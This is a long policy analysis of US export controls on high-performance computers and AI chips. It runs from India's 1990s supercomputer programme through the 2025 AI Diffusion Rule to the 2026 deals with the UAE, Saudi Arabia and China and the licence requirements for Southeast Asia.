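The PARAM was an achievement, but it did not catch up with American computers. In 1998 US officials estimated its theoretical performance at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India would not let them test it. That was roughly equal to five good desktop computers. American companies could sell machines more than three times as powerful to civilian buyers in India without a licence. India bought 19 American high-performance computers in the first 21 months of the tier system.

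US export denials clearly helped the Indian programme, most likely by giving an existing ambition more money and urgency. C-DAC began during the dispute, and India's nuclear and defence laboratories built their own computers because the United States had blocked Cray from selling for nuclear and space research. But India had been building its own reactors and satellites for years, and its weapons laboratories would hardly have relied on a foreign machine with a foreign guard. All 50 countries in tier 3 faced the same limits, yet GAO described domestic supercomputers in only three, China, India and Russia, each with a large weapons programme and many engineers.

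### What India gave in return

India accepted American guards in a government building to get the weather computer, despite its earlier objections about sovereignty. This concession secured one machine but did not change India's nuclear policy.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. American computers may have helped its weapons programme by then. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reports that the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer in 1996 to the Indian Institute of Science, which it calls a key site for missile research. This was the same institute that had waited in vain for its Cray. But a US Energy Department study found that ordinary personal computers were enough to design a simple nuclear weapon, so the controls could never have done much to stop India from becoming a nuclear power.

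The tests led to American sanctions, but the pressure did not last, even though India had still not signed the treaty. From 22 December 1999, exporters could use the licence exception for tier 3 computers in India, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

India and the United States later negotiated a bigger bargain, the nuclear agreement of 2005 to 2008. India put its civilian reactors under international inspection, kept its moratorium on nuclear tests, and brought its export rules into line with those of the main supplier countries. In return, it could buy reactors and uranium from abroad and keep its weapons. India then joined three of the four main export control groups, and in 2018 the United States added it to Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly close allies. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements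 for India* explains how this made licensing easier.

India did change its export policy for better access to technology, but the offer had to include much more than computers, and a shared worry about China helped. The computer tiers played no part. In late 2025, India was still in tier 3 under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, probably because of the bar that Congress wrote in 1997.

### Moving up a tier

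The president could move countries between tiers. To take one out of tier 3, he had to send Congress a justification and wait 120 days. The law did not let a country apply, and there was no list of reforms to complete.

Seven countries moved up from tier 3 between 2000 and 2011: Romania, Estonia, Lithuania, Latvia, Bulgaria, Albania and Croatia. The best evidence that reform mattered is Bulgaria's promotion in 2006, which the bureau attributed to the government's "success in strengthening its export control system". The Commerce Department gave similar reasons for Albania and Croatia, which had made reforms to join NATO and adopted accepted standards for export controls.

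But all seven joined NATO between 2004 and 2009, and they had far stronger reasons to reform than access to computers. By 2006 a higher tier saved Bulgaria's buyers some paperwork on a few very large machines, as a reward for reforms that Bulgaria was probably making anyway.

The biggest promotion came in January 2001, when the government merged tier 2 into tier 1 because it had decided that countries such as Kenya and Peru posed no threat. Those countries did not have to make any reforms to move up. Joining NATO did not guarantee promotion. Montenegro joined in 2017 and North Macedonia in 2020, but they were still in tier 3 in late 2025, perhaps because nobody had thought it worth the trouble to move them.

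Libya changed its policy the most. It gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, but American rules still grouped it with the tier 4 countries in April 2006. It had moved to tier 3 by late 2025. However, Libya was trying to escape sanctions on its whole economy, and computer controls were a trivial part of those sanctions.

Reaching the top tier for computers did not guarantee a country the same status for AI chips. Poland and the Baltic states had all reached the top computer tier by 2002, but the AI chip rule of January 2025 put them in its middle tier, which angered their governments, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

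### Where AI chips differ

The computer tiers failed mainly because the United States controlled finished machines but not the processors inside them. C-DAC could build later PARAM machines around American microprocessors because those chips were ordinary commercial products. The AI rules control the chip itself, and very few companies can design or manufacture a competitive one.

Clusters are also much larger now. In theory, about 170 desktop computers from 1998 could form a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS, and they would fit in a university basement. A leading AI developer needs many thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a small town. A country could link weaker chips instead, but it would need more of them and more electricity, and the connections between them would slow the work down.

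Substitutes for AI chips have therefore spread more slowly than fast desktop processors did in the 1990s, when a new processor could make an export limit obsolete within months. A low tier for AI chips should do more harm, and for longer, than a low tier did then. Moving to a higher tier should also be worth much more to a government than it was to Bulgaria's.

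## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework, usually called the Diffusion Rule, capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The computer tiers of the 1990s had limited the power of each machine, so buyers could get round them by linking small machines together. The Diffusion Rule instead limited the total computing power that could go to a country.

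### Who was in each tier

BIS began by requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, even to allies. It then relaxed the requirement for some countries:

- **First tier:** the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on.
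- **Middle tier:** most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil and the UAE. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them.
- **Barred tier:** Country Group D:5 and Macau. BIS presumed refusal, as it had before.

A company's treatment under the rule depended on where it was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A Polish company building a data centre in Germany could not use the exemption that German companies had.

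BIS gave two criteria for the first tier. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance the shared interests of the United States and its allies. A government can work toward the first by improving its customs service, but the second depends largely on what officials in Washington think of the country.

### The limits in H100s

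BIS set all the limits in TPP. An H100 scores about 15,830, so dividing by that number gives the equivalent in chips:

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same, doubled by a government agreement | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Approved company, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
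| Approved company, per country, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The country allocation covered only chips that BIS licensed from 2025 onwards, not those a country already had. Small orders needed no licence and did not count either. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a 2025 paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, points out that buyers might set up fictitious companies to place many small orders. BIS had partly dealt with this by treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer and by excluding sales through distributors. These measures would not stop a smuggler who registered several companies with no visible link between them.

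Weaker chips also fell outside the limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the cap. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory, which makes it much more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

The limits for approved companies were much higher than the country allocation. They applied to each company in each country, and the companies' chips did not count towards the country's total. Two approved companies could therefore have put 640,000 H100s in one country by 2027, almost 13 times its ordinary allocation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, gives the Emirati company G42 as an example of one that might apply for approval.

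Companies from the United States and other first-tier countries could get a separate approval to build data centres around the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Even the best terms available to middle-tier companies were meant to keep them behind. Under those terms, BIS set limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* lists these limits for each year, measured in H100s.

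The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. A country that put its whole ordinary allocation of 50,000 H100s in one data centre could have trained such a model in about two months, if the chips ran at a more realistic 40% of their combined full speed of about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. But approved operators needed further permission to train such models in middle-tier countries, unless the model was no more capable than the best one anyone could download. Without it, they could use most of their chips to serve customers, but not to catch up with the leading American developers.

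### What an approved operator had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security set 19 conditions for approved data-centre operators, many of them very specific:

- **Physical security:** no windows in the main server areas, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system around the perimeter with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
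- **Cybersecurity:** controls consistent with those the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with an outside assessor certifying them every year. Operators had to keep the weights of controlled models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them, so that nobody could copy the weights out unnoticed.
- **Personnel:** checks on everyone with unescorted access. Operators had to exclude people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of China or another barred country, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or sabotage.
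- **Ownership and suppliers:** no foreign control or influence from a barred country, no ties to its military, and no dependence on its advanced chips or networking equipment.
- **Accounting:** a full count of chips at each site twice a year, secure shipping, and a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft or loss.

BIS could inspect an operator's records and buildings, and withdraw approval if the operator broke the conditions. These checks were much closer to an FAA inspection than to a FATF evaluation, because inspectors could directly observe physical details such as whether a server room had windows. Most of the conditions applied to the company rather than its government, so a country with weak courts could still have hosted an approved data centre.

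Guards, assessors and staff checks were also expensive. A company buying 100,000 chips could justify the cost, but a university that wanted 3,000 would have been better off applying for an ordinary licence.

### Nothing on AI safety

None of the 19 conditions concerned AI safety. An operator did not have to test models for dangerous abilities, check that its customers had tested theirs, or report dangerous model behavior. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that users who met "robust security and safety standards" could get large quantities of chips, but it set only the security standards.

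The rule's closest thing to a safety condition was a ban on using the chips for human rights abuses, such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. The ban restricted what customers could do but didn't require anyone to make a model safer. The only role the rule gave the AI Safety Institute, the US government's testing body, was to help judge whether a closed model was more powerful than the best open one.

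BIS did argue that slowing the spread of AI would improve safety by giving researchers time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights spread around the world. Protecting weights also helps safety indirectly, because someone who steals them can remove a model's safeguards more easily. But a middle-tier government that wrote a strict AI safety law would have gained nothing under the rule.

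### What a government could gain

A government could as much as double its country's allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes agreements that would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States. Clean energy has little to do with preventing diversion, so its inclusion suggests that officials already saw the chips as useful for bargaining over other issues.

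A company from a middle-tier country could be approved as an operator only if its government had an arrangement with Washington, which either government could cancel. For a country like the UAE, the chance to get a national company approved was therefore worth far more than an extra 50,000 chips.

The rule included a space for listing countries that had given assurances, but BIS published it with no countries listed. BIS didn't specify which assurances would be enough or how long a decision would take, and even satisfactory assurances did not entitle a country to the full increase. FATF's action plans give a grey-listed government much more guidance.

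The rule also had no procedure for moving up to the first tier. BIS could have added a country by amending the list, but a government could not apply, ask for an evaluation or earn promotion by completing set reforms. PISM called the criteria "unclear" and questioned why Israel, Switzerland and so many EU members had been left out. It advised the EU members in the middle tier to lobby together for promotion and to work with American companies that opposed the rule, such as Nvidia. This was sensible advice, because no reforms would have guaranteed Poland a place in the first tier.

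### The case for the rule

The Biden administration wanted the rule to solve two problems. Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in other countries to buy chips they could not import, and a worldwide licence requirement would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) see where chips were going. Officials also worried that developers would build the largest data centres wherever land and electricity were cheap, which could leave the most advanced models in countries the United States did not fully trust. According to BIS, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and closely allied countries while still spreading American AI.

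Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo conceded that "no rule is perfect" but said her department had consulted industry and members of Congress, Export Compliance Daily reported. Sullivan said agencies had worked on the rule for eight months.

Supporters outside government mostly defended the rule on national security grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it "national security 101", according to Axios (2025). The AI developer Anthropic argued in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that export controls were essential to keeping America's lead in computing power as AI grew more capable. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had a commercial interest in the controls.

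The more important reason for this comparison, according to Carnegie's analysis, is that approved companies were exempt from the country cap, which gave foreign firms an incentive to adopt American standards. This is the clearest incentive in the rule and probably a strong one, since the companies that wanted the most chips also had the most money to spend on security.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia had over 80% of the market for these chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration's sweeping last-minute export controls* (2025), and stood to lose sales. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote for Nvidia that the rule was a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would weaken American companies without making the country safer.

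The complaint about secrecy was partly fair. BIS had consulted companies, but it published the rule before inviting public comments, as export law allows. It had received 67 comments by the time the comment period closed in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Finkle also objected, less convincingly, that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. Some gaming chips do score above 4,800 TPP, but BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, except in sales to barred-tier countries and companies based there.

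### Europe and the other governments in the middle tier

The rule put ten EU countries in the first tier and 17 in the middle tier. The 17 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004. Two members of the European Commission protested the same day in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, calling the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

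Members of the European Parliament objected that the rule divided the single market, where companies are supposed to trade and invest on equal terms. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) says they also feared for the EU's common approach to AI. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports that European officials and researchers worried the rule could affect plans to train models on the EU's shared supercomputers.

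For most of these countries, the limits would not soon have caused a shortage. Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, by PISM's count, so it could have increased its stock elevenfold before reaching its limit. PISM expected only minor effects at first, but thought Polish companies would eventually be unable to build leading models.

Much of the early anger at the rule was about rank. BIS had put Poland, a NATO ally that spends heavily on American weapons, in the same tier as countries with no alliance with the United States. This is similar to the stigma that Sharman described in tax havens, except that nobody had accused Poland of anything. The rule mainly damaged trust in Washington, and the United States needs that trust if it wants Polish customs officers to help catch smugglers.

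Outside the EU, the middle tier included close American partners such as Mexico, Switzerland and Israel. China, which was already barred, called the rule an abuse of export controls. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries dominated the rest, and said the rule could have the opposite of its intended effect.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

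The most common practical objection was that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. Seven Republican senators raised this objection in April 2025, when they urged the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, they warned that countries would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology.

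China had few AI chips to sell in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei, China's leading maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to buyers in China. Even if Huawei had exported all of them and each had been as good as an H100, they would have matched the full allocations of only four middle-tier countries. Kessler was defending export controls, so he had a reason to play down Huawei's capacity. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies a higher estimate for 2025 than Kessler's.

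Huawei's known attempts to export AI chips were small. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, about 6% of what the Diffusion Rule would have let Malaysia buy from American companies. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale.

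China's lack of chip exports is partly due to its own shortage, but American pressure may also have discouraged buyers. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that buying or using certain advanced Chinese chips could lead to heavy penalties, according to Jenner & Block.

China's leaders also seem to have thought they were behind. Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025 that the country lacked some "key core technologies" and must "face up to the gap", according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025). Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who went on to work for Anthropic, was not a neutral witness, but he was quoting Xi.

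In late 2026 Chinese companies were still using American chips in data centres abroad, and BIS restricted the practice that November in a rule covered in a later section. These companies would have had much less reason to rent Nvidia's chips if Huawei had been making plenty of competitive ones. They may have been short of Chinese chips or preferred American ones, and neither explanation suggests that Huawei could soon have supplied much of the middle tier.

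The senators' warning was therefore premature for 2025, and probably for 2026 too. Most middle-tier countries were far below their limits, and those that reached them could still have bought H20s or rented from American companies. The warning would have become stronger if Huawei's output had kept growing. A government that expected to stay in the middle tier for ten years might also have paid for inferior chips to avoid depending on Washington, as India did when it built its own supercomputers.

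### How the rule ended

Raimondo said when she announced the rule that she fully expected the next administration might change it. BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement.

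Some critics of the rule still favored tiers. Before the decision, the Carnegie Endowment had examined several alternatives, including repeal without a replacement and separate deals with each government, and concluded that a revised system of country tiers would be best. The Trump administration later considered rules that followed a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a draft with a simplified process for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, and calls it more restrictive and more complex than Biden's version.

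The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For the previous 18 months, the old rule had remained in the regulations while officials ignored it and the administration negotiated with individual governments. BIS confirmed in the new rule that it had never enforced the old one.

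Nobody knows whether the limits would have reduced smuggling, or whether operators would have met the security conditions in practice or only on paper. No country reached its allocation, so the rule provides no direct evidence of how buyers would have responded to a shortage. Governments' complaints are better evidence, because governments could resent their tier from the day BIS announced it. But the complaints may have been louder than usual, since everyone had a reason to lobby an incoming president who might change the rule.

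The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge the offer to governments. No country gave assurances in time to get a larger allocation, but governments had only four months and good reason to think the rule would not last. In the earlier example of a blacklisted country, reform was worth $800 million to the government and cost $500 million. If there is an even chance that the list will survive long enough for reform to pay off, the expected benefit falls to $400 million, and the government is better off waiting.

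## Access by bargain: the Gulf states and China

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the same week the president toured the Gulf announcing technology deals. For the next 18 months, a Gulf state's supply of American chips depended mainly on what its government could negotiate. The UAE, which had begun bargaining under President Biden, gained the most.

### G42's break with China

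G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. According to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, The New York Times reported on G42's Chinese ties in November 2023, and weeks later the company announced that it was cutting them.

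Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that G42 also reached a private understanding with BIS in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. BIS could make that threat because advanced chip exports to the UAE had begun to require a licence that year.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, drawn up in consultation with their governments. Microsoft (2024) says the agreement is binding and commits both companies to comply with laws on trade, security, "responsible AI" and business integrity. A White House official welcomed the investment because it had forced G42 to cut ties with Huawei, according to Fast Company Middle East's *White House praises $1.5 billion Microsoft-G42 deal for cutting Huawei ties*.

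The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was less sure. It had found extensive ties between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. It warned that "the devil is in the details" and wanted Congress and the executive branch to vet the agreement.

The UAE was on FATF's grey list throughout 2023, so its government faced both kinds of pressure at once. The country took almost two years to get off that list, while G42 committed within months to leaving China. But G42's task was much easier, since a few people at the top could decide to replace a supplier.

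### The campus and the chips

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, including protections against diversion.

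G42 had to wait another six months for chips. In November 2025 the US government let it buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By TPP, a GB300 is at least two and a half times as powerful as an H100, so the approval covered the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s or more. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country 50,000 H100s over three years, not counting chips allowed under the separate limits for approved companies.

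The 35,000 GB300s were still a small part of what the UAE wanted. They need about 70 megawatts, at roughly two kilowatts per chip including cooling. The first stage of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within the campus, is 200 megawatts and was due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The full campus could hold about 2.5 million such chips, so Washington kept plenty of leverage.

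It gave much of that leverage up in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a BIS rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group of mostly close allies that India had joined in 2018. Exporters still need a licence to send AI chips to most buyers in the UAE, but not to:

- government agencies, including the armed forces;
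- G42 and its cloud-computing company, Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. This route is clearer than the one the Diffusion Rule offered governments, but the standard for approval is vague. Officials weigh American security and foreign policy interests, along with the company's compliance record, case by case.

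The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again. The rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company would involve, but meeting that condition would take far more than good security.

BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's conduct. It called the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, and BIS keeps an export control officer there. It also cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS calls this foreign direct investment, but official statistics show only a small fraction of that sum as direct investment, so the figure presumably includes shares, bonds or pledges.

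Core42 is one of the main beneficiaries of the US decision to raise the UAE's export status. Its chief executive defended the decision against what he called inaccurate commentary, and the company says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

By November, the Gulf's dependence on one American supplier looked riskier. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes turmoil at Nvidia as a threat to the region's plans. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that the same turmoil, along with uncertain American policy, could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

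### Saudi Arabia and the unpublished terms

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched its AI company, Humain, in May 2025. That November, Humain got the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s on the same general terms. The Saudi government also had to give Washington assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to a document that Alper and Nellis of Reuters described in March 2026. The government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and later raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion, which is close to the country's annual GDP, so the figure is hard to take literally. The July 2026 rule gave Saudi companies no exemption like G42's.

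The two Gulf states and their companies made five main commitments:

| Commitment | Made by | What is public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Chinese suppliers and investments | G42 | G42's announcement and press reports | BIS |
| Follow rules on security and responsible AI | G42 and Microsoft | A general description | Not clear |
| Meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 and Humain | Only that phrase | BIS |
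| Prevent diversion | Both governments | General descriptions | BIS, with an officer in the UAE |
| Invest in the United States | Both governments | Headline sums | Nobody named |

Outsiders therefore know less about these arrangements than about the Diffusion Rule, which listed all 19 of its conditions for data-centre operators. The conditions for G42 and Humain may be just as strict, but other governments can't copy them without knowing what they are. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), published by the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish the conditions.

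The only commitment here that touches on AI safety is the mention of responsible AI in Microsoft's agreement with G42. The phrase could cover testing models for dangerous abilities, but it could equally mean a company ethics policy. The July 2026 rule has no safety condition.

### The draft rule of March 2026

In March 2026 officials were considering a rule that would have turned this kind of bargaining into a system. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The document that Alper and Nellis saw set terms by the size of the installation:

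- **Under 1,000 chips:** possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- **Up to 100,000:** assurances from the buyer's government to the US government.
- **Up to 200,000:** possibly visits by American export control officials.
- **200,000 or more:** security guarantees, or investment in American AI data centres.

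Two hundred thousand GB300s would draw about 400 megawatts, twice the first stage of Stargate UAE, so the top terms would have applied to very few projects. But the closest allies would have lost the exemption Biden's rule gave them. None of the reported terms concerned how developers test their models, and the draft did not cover model weights.

Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent chip diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The draft's top terms gave good reason for that worry, because they treated investment and security guarantees as alternatives, even though investing in a data centre in Texas does nothing to stop chips from being diverted from one in Riyadh.

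The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its Gulf deals, then withdrew the draft on 13 March. According to Freifeld of Reuters, an official said all the reported discussions had been preliminary, and a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration.

Three days later, the department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of complete packages of American AI technology. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe it as a separate initiative that ran alongside the draft. The government issued no general replacement for the Diffusion Rule until that November.

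### H200s for China

The Gulf deals at least rewarded countries that had moved closer to the United States. China remained in Country Group D:5, but in December 2025 Trump said it could buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

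The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure, is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the GB300 exceeds both limits.

An exporter has to show that:

- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers;
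- the total computing power of that model of chip sent to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received;
- the chips are not for military use, and no military user will get remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers, has described its physical security, and has named any remote users in China, Russia and six other countries;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

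BIS can verify the first two from sales records, and the laboratory verifies the last. The others depend on what happens inside Chinese data centres. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporters' claims by any method it considers appropriate, but inspectors would need access to the data centres. China refused such checks on American computers for years in the 1990s.

The laboratory tests chips, not AI models, so nothing in the list is a safety condition. Chinese buyers have to meet security conditions, but the list requires nothing of China's government, which did not have to change its laws or policies to make them eligible.

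The US government also takes up to 25% of the revenue from these sales, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. It collects this money through an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff can apply because Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must pass through American customs for testing on the way to China.

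Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that BIS licensed the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all of them were H200s, they would match the Diffusion Rule's full allocations for more than 17 middle-tier countries combined.

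Four of the approved buyers (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, and a listing does not automatically make a company a military user under export law. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS and is responsible for enforcing the conditions on these sales, pressed staff to approve them faster.

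Far fewer chips are known to have arrived. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). One reason was that Beijing required its own import licences, which kept most of each company's allowance out of the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Washington can't use access to chips as a reward if the other government doesn't want its companies to depend on American chips.

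### What other governments could conclude

The sales to China weaken the belief that better conduct brings better access. China got H200s although the rule mentions no change in its conduct towards the United States. Lebanon and Somalia, which are in the same country group and are not rivals in AI, still face a presumption of refusal. The month before Trump announced the sales, China had suspended new limits on its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Nobody has shown that China did this in exchange for the chips, but other governments could reasonably suspect it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

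Defenders of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, counters that they give China time to switch to its own chips. Both arguments are about competition with China rather than rewarding Chinese conduct.

The Gulf record is more mixed. G42 gave up Chinese partners after a specific threat and the prospect of a specific reward, before it received any large shipment of advanced chips. That is probably the fastest change in behaviour in any of these cases. It also met the conditions for a list that works: the loss would have been large, it would have fallen on people who could change the policy, and they could do what Washington asked. But G42 is one company with unusually close ties to its government, and outsiders can't check how complete its break with China was.

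The later Gulf deals look more like sales. The Commerce Department described them as deals in which both countries agreed to invest in the United States. The UAE had made most of its known changes on China by 2024, and afterwards it mainly added money and help in the Iran war. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the July 2026 rule as a reward for that help.

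Trump may also have a conflict of interest. Two weeks before the campus deal, a cryptocurrency company that his family part-owns announced that its digital currency would be used for a $2 billion investment by MGX. MGX is an Emirati state-backed investment company also chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon. The New York Times investigated both deals in 2025 and found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. BIS wrote in the July 2026 rule that it intends to look favourably on MGX's own chip applications.

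Washington therefore seems to have used access to change behaviour in 2023 and 2024, and since then mostly to have traded it for investment. In April 2027, BIS will decide whether to renew G42's approval. If it publishes what G42 had to do to keep the approval, other companies will have a standard to aim for. If it renews without explanation, they will have more reason to offer investment instead, and few countries can offer as much as the UAE.

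The United States could also have bargained for AI safety measures, such as a UAE law requiring developers to test powerful models, but nothing made public suggests that it did. Such a law would have cost the UAE almost nothing compared with the data centres it promised to finance, and its government wanted chips so badly that it would probably have agreed.

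## Southeast Asia and Brazil: chip diversion and the licence list of November 2026

The United States had much less leverage in Southeast Asia than in the Gulf, where it could make demands before allowing chip exports. Most companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence until November 2026, because the United States never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies obtained some of those chips, or the use of them. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for these four countries and Brazil, creating the closest thing so far to a grey list for compute.

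### How many chips reached China

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip in two main ways. Somebody can buy the chip in a third country and ship it to China, which breaks American law unless BIS has licensed it, or the company can rent a chip in a foreign data centre over the internet. Only the first is smuggling, but public discussion often confuses the two.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate of 140,000 is nearly three times a middle-tier country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule. But the range is too wide to show much more than that smuggling is probably large enough to matter.

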